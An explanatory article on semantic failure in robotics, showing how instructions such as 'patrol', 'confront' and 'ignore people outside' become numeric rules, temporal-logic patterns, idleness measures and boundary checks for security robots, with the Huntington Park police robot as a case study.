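# Semantic failure in robots: turning instructions such as "patrol" and "approach" into numeric rules

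## The guard robot and the meaning of semantic failure

In robotics, a semantic failure is a failure to correctly translate what a person wants into the software that runs a robot. People give instructions in ordinary words, such as "patrol the building" or "go up to that man", and rely on the listener to fill in what they leave out. A robot's software works with numbers and logical conditions, so somebody has to turn the words into those. Part of the meaning can be lost in the process, usually something the speaker thought too obvious to mention.

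*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) uses the term in this sense, defining semantic failures as "failures to accurately translate human intent into software". The paper is about who should answer for harm that unpredictable machines cause. William Smart and Cindy Grimm are roboticists at Oregon State University, and Woodrow Hartzog is a professor of law. They first presented the work in 2017 at We Robot, a yearly conference on robots and the law.

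### What the guard's instruction leaves out

Smart and colleagues' main example is a security robot that must patrol a warehouse and approach and question anyone it sees after business hours. A human guard could start work with only that instruction, but they point out three things it omits that the guard would understand. If the robot detects someone through a window, walking down the street, it should probably not leave the building to question them. Once it has questioned someone and established that the person is allowed to be there, it should probably not question them again. And when it approaches someone, it should stop at an appropriate distance.

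Each omission needs a different repair. The rule needs an exception for the passer-by, which works only if the robot can compute which side of the wall a person is on. To handle the cleared employee, the software has to store the result of the first conversation and match the person it meets later to that record. The stopping distance is a single number, but Smart and colleagues note that a distance that suits people in the United States may not suit people in Japan. All of these cases are ordinary, since warehouses have windows and anyone who works late may well meet the robot twice in a night.

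The guard robot is an illustration, but companies sell machines that do part of its work. *Viabot's sweeping robot is also a surveillance platform* (Stan, 2026) describes a robot that sweeps outdoor property and alerts human staff when its sensors detect loitering or trespassing. "Loitering" is at least as vague as "patrol", so someone has to decide how long a person may stand in a car park before it counts as loitering.

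### From a sensor reading to a movement

Following a guard robot through one cycle of its work helps show where meaning gets lost. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) divides a self-driving car into four functions, and the division fits a guard robot equally well. Sensing produces raw measurements. Understanding turns them into a description of the situation, such as "a person stands four metres ahead". Decision selects a response, and action sends the commands to the motors.

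The raw measurements have no meaning of their own. A digital camera measures how much red, green and blue light reaches each point of its sensor, and the robot's software does arithmetic on those numbers. Smart and colleagues describe a robot that has to find red balls. Its developer must decide which pixel values count as red. The robot then treats a shade just outside that set as not red, just as it does blue. The pixel values also describe the light and only indirectly the ball, so a white ball under a red lamp may look the same to the robot as a red ball under a white lamp.

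A boundary of this kind is a threshold that determines whether the robot acts. Many current detectors learn from example pictures and give a score instead of a yes or no, but the robot still needs a threshold to act on that score. Burton and colleagues describe how such a detector might assign an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could hardly tell from the first, the same object might get 26%, with 67% for a road sign. If the guard robot treated anything above 50% as a person, it would set off towards the intruder and a fraction of a second later stop classifying the intruder as a person. With the threshold at 20% it would keep going, but it would also mistake more objects, such as coat stands, for people.

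That 50% and the stopping distance are both parameters, numbers that somebody has set in the software. Parameters and rules together make up the specification, the precise statement of what the robot must do, written in logic, numbers or code. The guard's specification might include this rule: if the person score exceeds 0.5 and the time is after 18:00, drive towards the detected position and stop one metre short of it.

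*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), a survey of formal methods for autonomous systems, points out that without a specification it is hard or impossible to judge whether a robot works as intended. If the specification is imprecise, the robot may conform to one interpretation of a requirement while the regulator holds another. For example, "after business hours" could mean after six in the evening or whenever the warehouse is closed, and on a Sunday afternoon the two readings lead to opposite orders.

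Burton and colleagues call the distance between implicit intentions and the explicit specification the "semantic gap". One cause they give is that machines take over decisions, including some that used to require human interpretation. A human guard in the warehouse did this interpreting, so nobody had to write it down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what makes robots safe to deploy, uses a narrower term, the "semantic-physical gap", for abstract instructions that omit constraints of geometry, motion or contact. The stopping distance is one such constraint. When the robot questions an employee twice, the instruction lacks a rule of ordinary manners, not a physical constraint, so the broader term is more useful there.

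### Four kinds of failure

Smart and colleagues compare semantic failure with three other kinds. One is syntactic failure, which happens at a lower level, when the robot gets an object or a property of the world wrong. They imagine a robot that patrols an art museum at night with orders to photograph anyone it encounters. Its face-detection software responds to groups of pixel values that usually accompany a face. A good portrait also produces those values, so the robot may spend much of the night photographing paintings. The order to photograph people was translated correctly, but the robot mistook portraits for people.

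A testing failure occurs when someone omits a necessary test or carries it out badly. For example, the developers might record all their test data for the warehouse robot on moonless Friday nights, with few people about. On a Monday with a full moon, the colours in the camera image change, and several people may stand close together. A human guard would cope with these changes, but nobody has checked whether the robot can. A warning failure occurs when nobody tells users about a limit that they could have worked around. If the seller knows that the guard robot works poorly outdoors but does not tell the warehouse owner, the owner may send it to watch the loading yard.

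One accident can involve all four kinds of failure. Smart and colleagues give the example of the May 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown while his Tesla was driving on Autopilot. In their sketch, the syntactic failure was that the sensors misidentified a truck as a cloud. The semantic failure concerned the intention that the car detect everything it might hit. The testing failure was the lack of a test with backlit white objects, and the warning failure was not telling the driver that the sensors could not work properly with the sun in certain positions.

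The official account is different. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that the design let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance and warnings, so some warnings did exist. The sketch shows how the four categories can divide up a single event, but it doesn't explain well why this accident happened.

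### Developer, procurer, end-user

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart separate three roles in the making of a robot. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (2017), their companion paper for a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, describes these roles most fully. End-users use the finished application. They are experts in their own work and need no deep understanding of the technology. Procurers assemble the application for a particular job from existing components. Developers build those components, the sensors and algorithms, and are largely indifferent to how others use them. For the guard robot, the end-user might be the warehouse owner, the procurer a security firm that puts the robot together, and the developer the company that makes its person detector. One company can play two of the roles.

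In this scheme, end-users and developers each talk to procurers but not directly to each other. The instruction is therefore passed on twice and can lose detail each time. For example, the owner asks the security firm for a robot that questions anyone in the building after hours, forgetting the cleaners who arrive at ten. The security firm then asks the developer for a detector that finds people. The developer supplies one that does very well on people who are standing up but misses an intruder crouching behind a crate. Nobody has been obviously careless, since the owner has never had to think about detectors, nor the developer about burglars.

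Warnings travel along the same chain in the opposite direction, from developer to procurer to end-user, which is why Smart and colleagues call warning failures in many ways the inverse of semantic failures. They also say it is largely up to the developer to show the procurer how a phrase has been turned into algorithms, and up to the procurer to do the same for the end-user. In their example, a developer asked for a robot that finds people in red shirts should reply that no such detector exists, and that the available method finds red, person-shaped blobs and will fail under a blue light or with an apple in range.

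### The guard's vocabulary in numbers

The 2018 conference paper works through this exchange for a guard robot in a factory. The procurer lists the nouns, verbs and modifiers (attributes, such as a person's pose) that the job needs. Next to each, the developer writes how the machine will implement it. The list below summarises their entries.

| Word | How the robot realises it |
|---|---|
| Person | An infrared camera with a clear line of sight finds a person-shaped blob |
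| Equipment | A laser scan at knee height finds an obstacle that is not a wall |
| Space | The area on the building's blueprint, which shows doors and windows |
| Security pass | An RFID tag (a small radio label), detectable within ten feet |
| Patrol | Visit all physically accessible places, cover *n* square metres an hour, backtrack as little as possible |
| Confront | Move within 3 feet of the detected person and ask for a pass |
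| Raise alarm | Send a wireless signal |
| Detect | Laser or camera registers a new object, and does so from several locations |
| Verify pass | The scanner reads a known RFID tag |
| Person's pose | Vertical, prone or sitting |
| Lighting | Dim, or lights on |

Stating the words as numeric rules lets people dispute their definitions, which is much of the reason for doing it. The rule for "patrol" still includes a value, *n*, that someone has to choose. The rule for "detect" requires that an object show up from several locations, which guards against a momentary glitch but suits a misplaced crate better than a burglar who keeps moving.

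The scanner can read a pass from ten feet away, but the robot checks for one only after it has come within three feet and asked. It will therefore confront an employee who has a valid pass in their pocket, even though it could have read the pass from farther away. It's unclear from the word "confront" whether the factory's owner wants this, perhaps because a visible challenge may deter thieves, or whether nobody noticed the problem. Detecting a valid pass within ten feet also doesn't prove who is carrying it, so an intruder who stands next to the real security guard might get through the check.

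The list of words is the framework's bottom layer, called syntax by Grimm and colleagues. The layer above it, semantics, joins the words into statements about what to recognise and when to act. The robot always patrols. When it detects a person, it confronts them, then verifies their pass, and raises the alarm if the verification fails. Each kind of recognition also gets a rough likelihood, medium for a person and low for a change in the equipment. Grimm and colleagues point out a mistake in these statements, which is that the robot would keep confronting the same person endlessly.

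The third layer, assumptions, states the range of conditions that the procurer expects. For a word like "hot", this could be 35 degrees Celsius and above. For the factory, it includes the possibility that a person crouches to hide, and the expectation that the human guard comes round only once an hour and always turns on the lights. Writing down the assumptions lets the developer and the procurer negotiate over them. For example, the knee-height laser has trouble with tall, thin objects and with bright daylight. The developer can add a second, vertical scanner, or the procurer can narrow the assumptions so that all tall, thin objects go into containers and no part of the floor gets full sun. The second option requires changes to the building, so the owner should be told.

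The top level consists of scenarios, which are complete examples of the job from beginning to end. For patrolling, the procurer sets bounds on the size of the space, the number of corners and the spacing of the equipment. The robot succeeds if it visits every part within a given time, detects new equipment with a given probability, and triggers at most one false alarm in a given number of patrols. For burglary, a single intruder enters, tries to steal an object and leaves, and the robot succeeds if it detects 80% of such intruders. The 80% figure is only an example, but it makes explicit that the robot may miss one burglar in five, and few people who say "guard the factory" have a miss rate in mind.

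This exercise fills in one of the three omissions in the warehouse story, the stopping distance, and exposes another, the repeated questioning. It does not address the third, the passer-by, because the robot must confront anyone it detects, wherever that person is, even though the blueprint shows the windows.

### A person behind glass

In the 2021 article, Smart and colleagues supply the missing requirement by having the procurer tell the developer that the robot should ignore people outside the window. The developer turns this into two steps: detect the person, then determine whether the person is beyond the building's wall. Smart and colleagues add that the second step can go wrong if the robot's localisation, its estimate of its own position and heading on the map, is incorrect.

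Suppose the robot rolls up to a window and asks a pedestrian outside for a pass. If nobody gave it a rule about people outside, the failure is semantic. But a robot with the right rule can do the same thing. Say it looks along the wall at a person ten metres away, and its heading estimate is off by five degrees. The person's computed position then shifts sideways by 10 × sin 5°, or about 0.87 metres, which is enough to place a pedestrian standing half a metre outside the glass inside the warehouse. This failure is syntactic because the robot has got a fact about the world wrong. A bystander could not distinguish the two failures without a record of the computed positions.

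Glass makes matters worse, because what a sensor picks up at a window depends on the sensor. The robot in the 2018 list finds people with an infrared camera. If that means an ordinary thermal camera, it will never find the pedestrian. Glass acts as a mirror for the radiation that such cameras measure, as the thermal camera maker FLIR explains in *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Walls?* In fyysika.ee's *Window in the infrared camera*, a thermal image taken towards a window on a winter day shows mainly the room and the photographer. According to Hogan's *Thermal Sensing with Short-Wave Infrared Detectors*, glass stops mid- and long-wave infrared, but detectors for short-wave infrared work through regular glass lenses. The phrase "infrared camera" therefore leaves open whether the robot can detect people in the street.

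The mirror can also make the robot ignore a real intruder. Someone inside the warehouse may appear to a thermal camera only as a reflection in a window. If the software assumes that everything the camera detects is straight ahead, it will place the intruder on the pavement behind the glass, and the robot will follow its rule to ignore people outside. Measuring the distance with a laser doesn't reliably solve this. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that laser light may pass through glass, bounce off it or return only weakly, and presents a system that adds the missing panes to a robot's map. In tests across nine building-scale scenes, the best version covered 85% of the glass.

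Under these definitions, the overlooked intruder could be either a syntactic failure, because the robot put a person in the wrong place, or a semantic one, because nobody specified what to do about reflections. Grimm and colleagues count faulty logic, faulty algorithms and relationships that the procurer left out as semantic failures, which could include a calculation that doesn't account for mirrors. Smart and colleagues discuss the boundary of "red" under syntactic failure, although what should count as red is surely a question of meaning. Carmakers use a similar division. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) separates insufficient specification from insufficient performance, and covers hazards from both.

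A rough test is to imagine the same robot with perfect knowledge of where everyone is. If it would still go after the pedestrian, the fault lies in the rules; otherwise, it lies in the sensing. By this test, the missing rule is a semantic failure, and the heading error and the reflection are syntactic failures.

The test works less well on the numbers that developers add to cope with imperfect sensors. Computed positions are never exact, so the software needs a margin, which is how far beyond the wall a person must be to count as outside. With no margin, the robot will ignore some intruders who stand just inside a window. With a margin of one metre, it will catch more of them, but it will also challenge more people who have merely stopped on the pavement. Somebody has to choose between bothering pedestrians and missing burglars. The warehouse owner is the person who knows which is worse,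 but probably doesn't know that the margin exists.

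## "Patrol": which places, in what order and how often

To plan a night's route, a robot needs more than Grimm and colleagues' one-line rule for "patrol". It needs a list of places, the order in which to visit them, and a number for how soon to return to each. Somebody also has to decide what may interrupt the patrol and what counts as visiting a place. Human guards work out most of this on their first night by walking round and noticing which doors matter.

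### A commercial robot's requirements

In 2026 five students at Carnegie Mellon University worked on patrol software for the K7, a security robot made by Knightscope. Knightscope sponsored the project, called PatrolKnight (Dong, Ko and colleagues, *Spring Test Plan*, 2026). In the project's *System Requirements*, published by Carnegie Mellon University, patrolling means that robots "autonomously patrol along predefined paths". The user picks waypoints on the map for the robot to follow, and an AI model can suggest more from historical data. The planner then generates several candidate routes, scores them on factors that may include path length, safety margins and risk, and chooses one. An emergency alarm can change the robot's destination during a round.

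The list sets exact limits for driving. The robot must stay within 5 cm of its path at a constant 1.5 metres per second. The planner must find a collision-free route within five seconds, and the user's waypoints must reach the robot's software within 50 milliseconds. No requirement sets how soon the robot must return to a waypoint, so it could meet every numeric requirement on the list by driving its path once and then parking.

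*Critical Design Review* (Dong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists "efficient and reliable patrol coverage" as a user need but omits the time between visits, which would be a natural way to measure it. This leaves whoever sets up the patrol to decide how often the robot visits each place, and under another requirement that person needs no prior knowledge of robots.

### Visiting and patrolling in temporal logic

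Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can specify what a route must achieve, and a planner then chooses the route. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 natural-language mission requirements from five years of papers at four leading robotics venues. They used these to build a catalogue of 22 patterns, each of which pairs an intention in English with a template formula.

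The patterns mainly use two operators, F and G. F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment, and G *p* means that it holds now and at every later moment. If A stands for "the robot is in the loading bay", then F A requires at least one visit there. G F A requires that, at every moment, the robot is in the loading bay or will be there later, so it has to keep coming back. The "visit" pattern requires F for every place on the list, and the "patrolling" pattern requires G F for every place. Other patterns restrict the order of the visits or how evenly they are divided among the places. In the examples below, D is a place not on the list.

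| Pattern | Requirement for places A, B and C | A round that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Reach each place at least once, in any order | A, B, then stay at B |
| Patrolling | Keep returning to every place, in any order | A, B, C once, then only A and C |
| Ordered patrolling | Never go to a place before the one that precedes it | A, C, B |
| Strict ordered patrolling | In addition, never return to a place before going on to the next | A, D, A, B, C |
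| Fair patrolling | Keep the numbers of visits within one of each other | A, B, A, C, repeated |

Menghi and colleagues say strict ordered patrolling is commonly used for night-time surveillance of a building. The rule is hard to follow in a warehouse. If a dead-end aisle opens off the loading bay, a robot that checks the aisle must return through the bay, and that second pass breaks the rule.

Ordinary English rarely makes clear which pattern the speaker wants. "Visit the kitchen and the office" could mean both in any order, or the kitchen first. If it means the kitchen first, an expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and". But this formula also allows the robot to go to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. Menghi and colleagues fix this by adding the condition that the robot stay out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

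The template for "sequenced patrolling" is meant to keep the robot visiting places one after the other, but it doesn't enforce their order. For three places, the formula is G F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F C)). A robot that repeats C, B, A forever satisfies it, because after any moment there is a later A, after that A a later B, and after that B a later C. The formula is equivalent to plain patrolling, and only the ordered variants impose a direction.

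Menghi and colleagues tested the catalogue's coverage on 436 requirements, nearly all from applications that ran on real robots. Two of them independently tried to express each requirement using the catalogue's patterns. The patterns could not express 66 of the requirements, and at least one reader found another 102 ambiguous. The readers chose the same patterns for 112 and different patterns for the remaining 156, although neither had found those 156 ambiguous. Some of the different patterns may produce the same behaviour, so the 156 are not necessarily all differences in meaning. But both readers had helped to write the catalogue, so a warehouse owner and a contractor would be unlikely to agree more often.

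One scenario, which the team defined with Bosch and PAL Robotics, is close to the guard robot's job. A robot checks a shop for intruders at night and reports any it finds. The specification combines patrolling with an "instantaneous reaction", G (intruder → report). The robot must therefore report an intruder at the moment of detection, but there is no time limit on the search.

### Adding a time limit

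A robot that visits the loading bay (A) once a year satisfies G F A just as well as one that visits every ten minutes. No finite record of its movements could prove a breach, because the robot might still return, however long it has been away. To make the rule testable, someone has to add a time limit, such as requiring that the next visit to A always be at most twenty minutes away.

That number can differ from place to place. *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy* (2025) gives each place in a chosen subset its own maximum absence and looks for the best overall strategy within those limits. A warehouse owner might allow a ten-minute absence from the cage with the expensive goods and set no limit for the corridor outside the canteen.

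In *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (2024), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues added 22 patterns to the catalogue for quantities such as time, energy and probability. They based these on 51 requirements from papers published from 2014 to 2019, then tested the result on 21 from the following two years. The patterns could express 20 of the 21, and the software could translate 15 of those 20 into a formal logic.

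The running example is an electronics store where two robots clean and patrol after closing time. The robots should alternate between the two jobs so that no intruder goes undetected while the robots clean for "long periods of time". The new patterns let an engineer set a number for "long", but the engineer still has to get that number from the store.

Even when an instruction includes a number, the choice of pattern matters. The "repeat" pattern makes a robot perform a mission every *v* time units. After each performance, the robot must not perform the mission again for the first *v* − 1 units and must perform it at unit *v*. A robot told to pass the loading bay every twenty minutes therefore fails if it returns after fifteen, though most people who gave a guard the same instruction would be happy with that.

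The "at most" pattern sounds closer to what they want, but when it applies to a quantity that builds up during the mission, its translation limits the quantity's expected value, the average over the ways the mission could go. If an engineer treats the time between visits as such a quantity, a limit of twenty minutes still allows an occasional gap of forty.

### Idleness

Research on robotic patrolling has a standard measure for these gaps. The idleness of a place is the time since a robot last visited it. In *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues write it as *i*ₖ(*t*) = *t* − *t*ₖ, where *t*ₖ is the time of the last visit to place *k*. With *K* places and a mission of length *T*, they compute two summary figures:

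- Average idleness = (1/*T*) Σₜ (1/*K*) Σₖ *i*ₖ(*t*), the mean over all places and all moments.
- Worst idleness = the largest value of *i*ₖ(*t*) at any place and any moment.

Suppose the guard robot drives a 600-metre circuit of the warehouse at 0.5 metres per second, so one lap takes twenty minutes. At each point on the circuit, idleness (the time since the robot's last visit) climbs steadily from zero to twenty minutes and drops back to zero when the robot passes. The worst idleness is twenty minutes and the average is ten. An owner who is told that the average idleness is ten minutes may think the robot visits each point every ten minutes, when it actually visits every twenty.

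The average can also hide a neglected place. If nine of ten places get a visit every ten minutes and the tenth gets one every two hours, the average idleness is (9 × 5 + 60) / 10, or 10.5 minutes. That is almost the same as on the circuit, but the worst idleness is two hours.

Both figures depend on what counts as a visit. Kobayashi and colleagues count a place as visited once a robot comes within a set distance of its centre. This works well in the large, open area without obstacles that they assume. In a warehouse, a robot three metres from an aisle's centre may be on the far side of a full rack and see nothing of the aisle. A better rule there would require the camera to have a clear view of the floor. Timing can also start at different points in a visit. *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy* counts from the robot's departure, which matters if the robot has just spent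 ten minutes in the aisle questioning someone.

A visit is of little use to a human guard who hasn't heard about it, so Kobayashi and colleagues also measure the age of the information that has reached the operators' base station. If the robot passes the far aisle at 1:40 and again at 2:00, but gets within radio range of the guard's desk only 15 minutes after each pass, then just before 2:15 the guard's latest information about that aisle is 35 minutes old, even though the worst idleness is 20 minutes.

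Interruptions further lengthen the gaps between visits. Suppose an alarm calls the robot away 12 minutes into a 20-minute lap, and the detour takes 10 minutes. If the robot resumes where it left off, it reaches the next stretch of the circuit 30 minutes after its last visit there. If it returns to the start and begins a new lap, that gap grows to 42 minutes. The instruction "Patrol, but respond to alarms" allows either program, and the owner may not discover which one the robot follows until after a theft on the last part of the route.

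For a single robot, finding the tour with the lowest idleness amounts to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest closed route through a set of points. The robot then repeats that route all night.

### A thief on the twenty-minute circuit

A robot passes each spot on its circuit every 20 minutes, and a thief needs five minutes at one of them. If the thief arrives at a random moment, the probability that the robot passes during the theft is 5/20, or 25%. A thief who has timed the robot can start just after it passes and leave 15 minutes before it returns, so the robot never meets this thief. The robot's route and idleness are the same in both cases.

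Speed helps much more against the random thief than against the thief with a watch. At the 1.5 metres per second in the Carnegie Mellon requirements, a lap takes six minutes and forty seconds, and the chance of meeting the random thief rises to 75%. The thief with a watch can still finish with more than a minute and a half to spare. Preventing any undisturbed five-minute job requires cutting the worst idleness to five minutes, which takes either a speed of two metres per second or four evenly spaced robots at the original speed.

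The calculation assumes that the robot notices a thief only on reaching the spot. If it can see thirty metres along the route in both directions, the spot stays in view for two minutes on each lap, and the chance of detecting the random thief rises to 7/20, or 35%. The thief with a watch still avoids detection by waiting until the robot is out of sight.

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, ran a much larger version of this comparison. They simulated teams of one to twelve robots on three maps under four patrol strategies, and then played the recordings to several kinds of simulated intruder. An intruder succeeded if no robot visited the chosen place for the length of the attack. Averaged over the tests with 90-second attacks, the success rates were:

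| Intruder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Strikes at a random place and time | 50% |
| Strikes as soon as a robot leaves a place | 33% |
| Watches the robots and learns their habits | 69% |
| Knows everything, including what the robots will do next | 98% |

The learning intruder was a small neural network that started with no knowledge of the building or the patrol strategy. Across all attack lengths, it succeeded 60% of the time when it had five minutes for the whole attempt and 76% when it had an hour. Adding robots lowered its success rate, but only from 91% against one robot to 44% against twelve.

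Striking right after a robot leaves worked worse than choosing at random, which is surprising because this tactic never fails on the fixed circuit. Ward and colleagues explain that some of the patrol strategies often send a robot straight back to the place it has just left.

The simulated intruders could see the position of every robot and the idleness of every place at all times, and nobody suspected them until they struck. Ward and colleagues have in mind a trusted insider who has turned against the company. A burglar watching from the fence would learn the robots' movements more slowly, but could still learn a fixed twenty-minute loop quickly.

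### Randomised patrols

Keeping idleness low and catching an intruder are different goals. *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol* (2025) treats them as separate versions of the patrolling problem and addresses only the first. Much of the research on the second uses security games, which are mathematical models of a defender and an attacker. In a Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to a way of patrolling, then the attacker observes it and picks the best response. The defender therefore looks for a patrol that does well even against someone who has studied it. Such a patrol is usually partly random, so the attacker may know the probabilities but can't know the outcome on a given night.

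Suppose the robot can check only one of two rooms before the thief finishes. Room A holds goods worth $3,000 and room B goods worth $1,000. If the robot always checks A, the thief takes $1,000 from B. If it tosses a fair coin, the thief robs A and gets $1,500 on average, which is worse for the owner than always checking A. If the robot checks A with probability *p*, the thief can expect 3,000 × (1 − *p*) dollars from A and 1,000 × *p* from B. The two are equal at *p* = 3/4, where the thief can expect only $750 from either room. The right probabilities therefore depend on what each room is worth, which the word "patrol" doesn't specify.

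On a larger map, designers often use a Markov chain, in which the robot picks its next place at random with probabilities that depend on where it is now. As Ward and colleagues note, almost all of these game-theoretic methods handle only a single defender, and someone has to recompute the probabilities whenever the environment changes. In a warehouse, a row of pallets blocking an aisle could make this necessary.

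Randomness also leaves some places unvisited for longer. Suppose the robot on the twenty-minute circuit turns back half the time, one minute after it passes the thief's spot. A thief who starts work as soon as the robot leaves now has an even chance of meeting it two minutes later. But when the robot turns back, it reaches the stretch just beyond the turning point only after a full lap in the other direction, so that stretch goes forty minutes without a visit instead of twenty. A patient thief can also wait to see which way the robot goes. To counter that, the robot must be able to turn at many points, which makes the gaps between visits still more uneven.

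Simulations by Ward and colleagues show that random movement can make a patrol less effective. One of their four strategies sent each robot to a randomly chosen neighbouring place, avoiding only the places that other robots were already heading for. It did worst against the learning intruder, which succeeded 74% of the time. Against the best strategy, in which the robots divide up the places by a kind of auction, the same intruder succeeded 64% of the time. The random robots sometimes left large areas empty for long periods, and the intruder learned to recognise these moments without having to predict any robot's next move. A small trial with three real robots in an office gave similar results. Ward and colleagues conclude that a patrol against intelligent intruders must give some weight to efficient coverage, even if this makes it more predictable.

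This suggests that the guard robot should choose at random where to go and when, within a limit on worst idleness. Strict ordered patrolling rules out most of those choices because it fixes the sequence of places and leaves only the timing free. The pattern catalogue suggests it for a building at night, but an engineer who uses it there should at least vary the pauses.

### Deter, detect or respond

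All the numbers so far are for a patrol meant to catch thieves. An owner may instead want the robot to deter thieves or respond to incidents. The PatrolKnight documents mix these aims. Dong and colleagues list real-time awareness of abnormal activity among the users' needs, while Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* promises "strong physical deterrence".

To deter people, the robot has to be seen, so frequent passes by the gate matter more than how long a locked storeroom goes unvisited. A predictable timetable may do little harm to deterrence. Detection depends on how worst idleness, the longest time any place goes unvisited, compares with the time a thief needs, and on how hard the visits are to predict. Response depends on how long the robot takes to reach a random trouble spot. On the 600-metre circuit at 0.5 metres per second, the farthest point is 300 metres away if the robot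 can reverse, so it needs up to ten minutes and five on average. If it cannot reverse, both times double. A robot parked in the middle of the building, with fixed cameras to call it, might well respond faster than one that patrols.

In June 2019 the police of Huntington Park, California, put a Knightscope K5 robot into service in Salt Lake Park under the name HP RoboCop. Security Today's *California Police Forces Use* (2019) reports that the city's announcement described it as "an extra set of eyes" for places that officers might not have time to patrol regularly. Police records in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* also suggest that the robot was meant to act as a visual deterrent and provide round-the-clock surveillance.

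Later that year, when a fight broke out in the park's parking lot, Cogo Guebara pressed the robot's emergency button several times. According to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, the robot told her to get out of the way and continued along its programmed path, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Someone else had to call 911. Fifteen minutes later, a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

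The button called Knightscope, not the police, who also could not view the robot's live video. Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help* cites the police chief, Cosme Lozano, as saying the robot could not summon officers. Both articles rely on reporting by NBC News, so they do not independently confirm what happened.

As far as these accounts show, the robot drove its route without trouble. The failure was semantic. A bystander would expect an emergency button on a machine marked "POLICE" to send the police, but neither the phone connection nor the route planner was set up to do that. If nobody had told park visitors where the calls went, that was also a failure to warn them. A requirement like the one in the Carnegie Mellon list, that an emergency alarm change the robot's destination, would have covered part of the problem if a button press had been defined as an alarm.

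Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces a police analysis that credits the robot with a positive effect. Between June and December, crime and incident reports in the park fell from 48 in 2018 to 26 in 2019, and citations fell from 120 to 38. Arrests rose from 11 to 14, which the analysis also counts in the robot's favour. These figures are consistent with deterrence, but they cover a single park with no comparison site. The analysis also reports a 10% drop in "calls for service", but this figure covers all police activity in the park, including what officers started themselves. Officers who expected the robot to watch the park may have gone there less often and written fewer citations.

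By February 2020, according to Knightscope, the button connected people directly to police dispatchers. The patrol also needs a rule for button presses, because a robot that connects the call but keeps to its route will still drive away from the person asking for help.

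## Where a patrolling robot may go

A patrol route doesn't limit where a robot can end up, because the robot leaves the route whenever it steers round a pallet, answers an alarm or goes up to a person. A human guard who sees someone in the street through a window stays inside, because the job covers only the building. To do the same, the robot needs a map, a boundary on that map, an estimate of its own position, and a rule for people outside the boundary. Any one of these can be wrong even when the others are right.

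### The map, the boundary and the rule

A robot typically makes its map by driving round the building while a laser scanner measures distances. The map is a grid of cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown, and it shows the building as it was that day. If the loading door was open, the map shows free floor continuing through the doorway into the yard. Laser light can also pass through a window, so a strip of pavement may appear as floor. The grid doesn't mark the yard or the pavement as outside, so somebody has to add that.

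Whoever adds it has to decide where the boundary runs. It could follow the building's wall, but the owner's land may extend to a fence twenty metres farther out, or a tenant may rent only half the building. A robot could instead look for the edge with its sensors. Smart and colleagues describe a self-driving wheelchair that might mistake an empty street for an empty pavement because it sensed no kerb at that point. A boundary drawn on a map doesn't depend on sensing a kerb, but it helps only while the robot's estimate of its own position is correct.

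The rule for people outside is also easy to get wrong. In Smart and colleagues' example, the procurer tells the developer "do not care about people outside the window". A robot that followed this literally would ignore a man with a crowbar until he had climbed in. A human guard might not go out to question him, but would watch him and call the police. The owner only wanted the robot not to approach people in the street, but under the procurer's instruction it would not notice them either.

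### A heading error of three degrees

A heading error of three degrees can be enough to make the robot map a pedestrian outside the building as indoors. Suppose the robot is three metres from the outer wall and detects a person ten metres away, standing 30 cm beyond the glass. The error shifts the person's computed position by 10 × sin 3°, or 0.52 metres. Because the robot views the wall at an angle, about 0.50 metres of this shift is perpendicular to the wall. If the shift is towards the building, the robot places the person 20 cm inside and approaches to ask for a pass.

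Small timing faults can cause an error of this size. If a robot is turning at 30° per second and its software pairs a camera image with a heading that is a tenth of a second old, the heading will be off by 3°.

The shift grows with distance, from 0.26 metres at five metres to 1.05 metres at twenty, and also depends on the angle. If the robot looks straight out of the window, the same error shifts the person's computed position along the pavement and changes its distance from the wall by only 10 × (1 − cos 3°) metres, or 1.4 cm. A fixed safety margin is therefore too small for distant people and larger than necessary for close ones. For a 3° error, a margin of about 5 cm per metre of distance would fit better.

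The robot could also measure the person and the wall in the same scan, without using the map. A wrong heading would then rotate both by the same angle, so the person would stay on the correct side of the wall. This works well for brick, but a laser scanner may miss the glass, through which the robot can see the street.

A robot may question a passer-by through a window because it has wrongly calculated that the person is inside the warehouse after hours. Everything it does after that calculation fits its orders. An owner who sees this will probably conclude that nobody told the robot about the street, because a human guard who did the same thing would more likely have misunderstood how far the job extends than mistaken the street for the inside of the building. Adding a rule about people outside will not help, because the robot already has one.

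The pattern of mistakes over several nights can help distinguish a missing rule from a heading error. A robot without the rule will go after pedestrians at every window, including those straight ahead. A heading error causes mistakes mainly at a distance and at a slant, and probably not every night. The robot may also correct such a mistake on the way, because within five metres of the pedestrian the error shifts the computed position by less than 30 cm. A robot that keeps recomputing the position will then stop partway and return to its route.

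### Keep-out zones and speed zones

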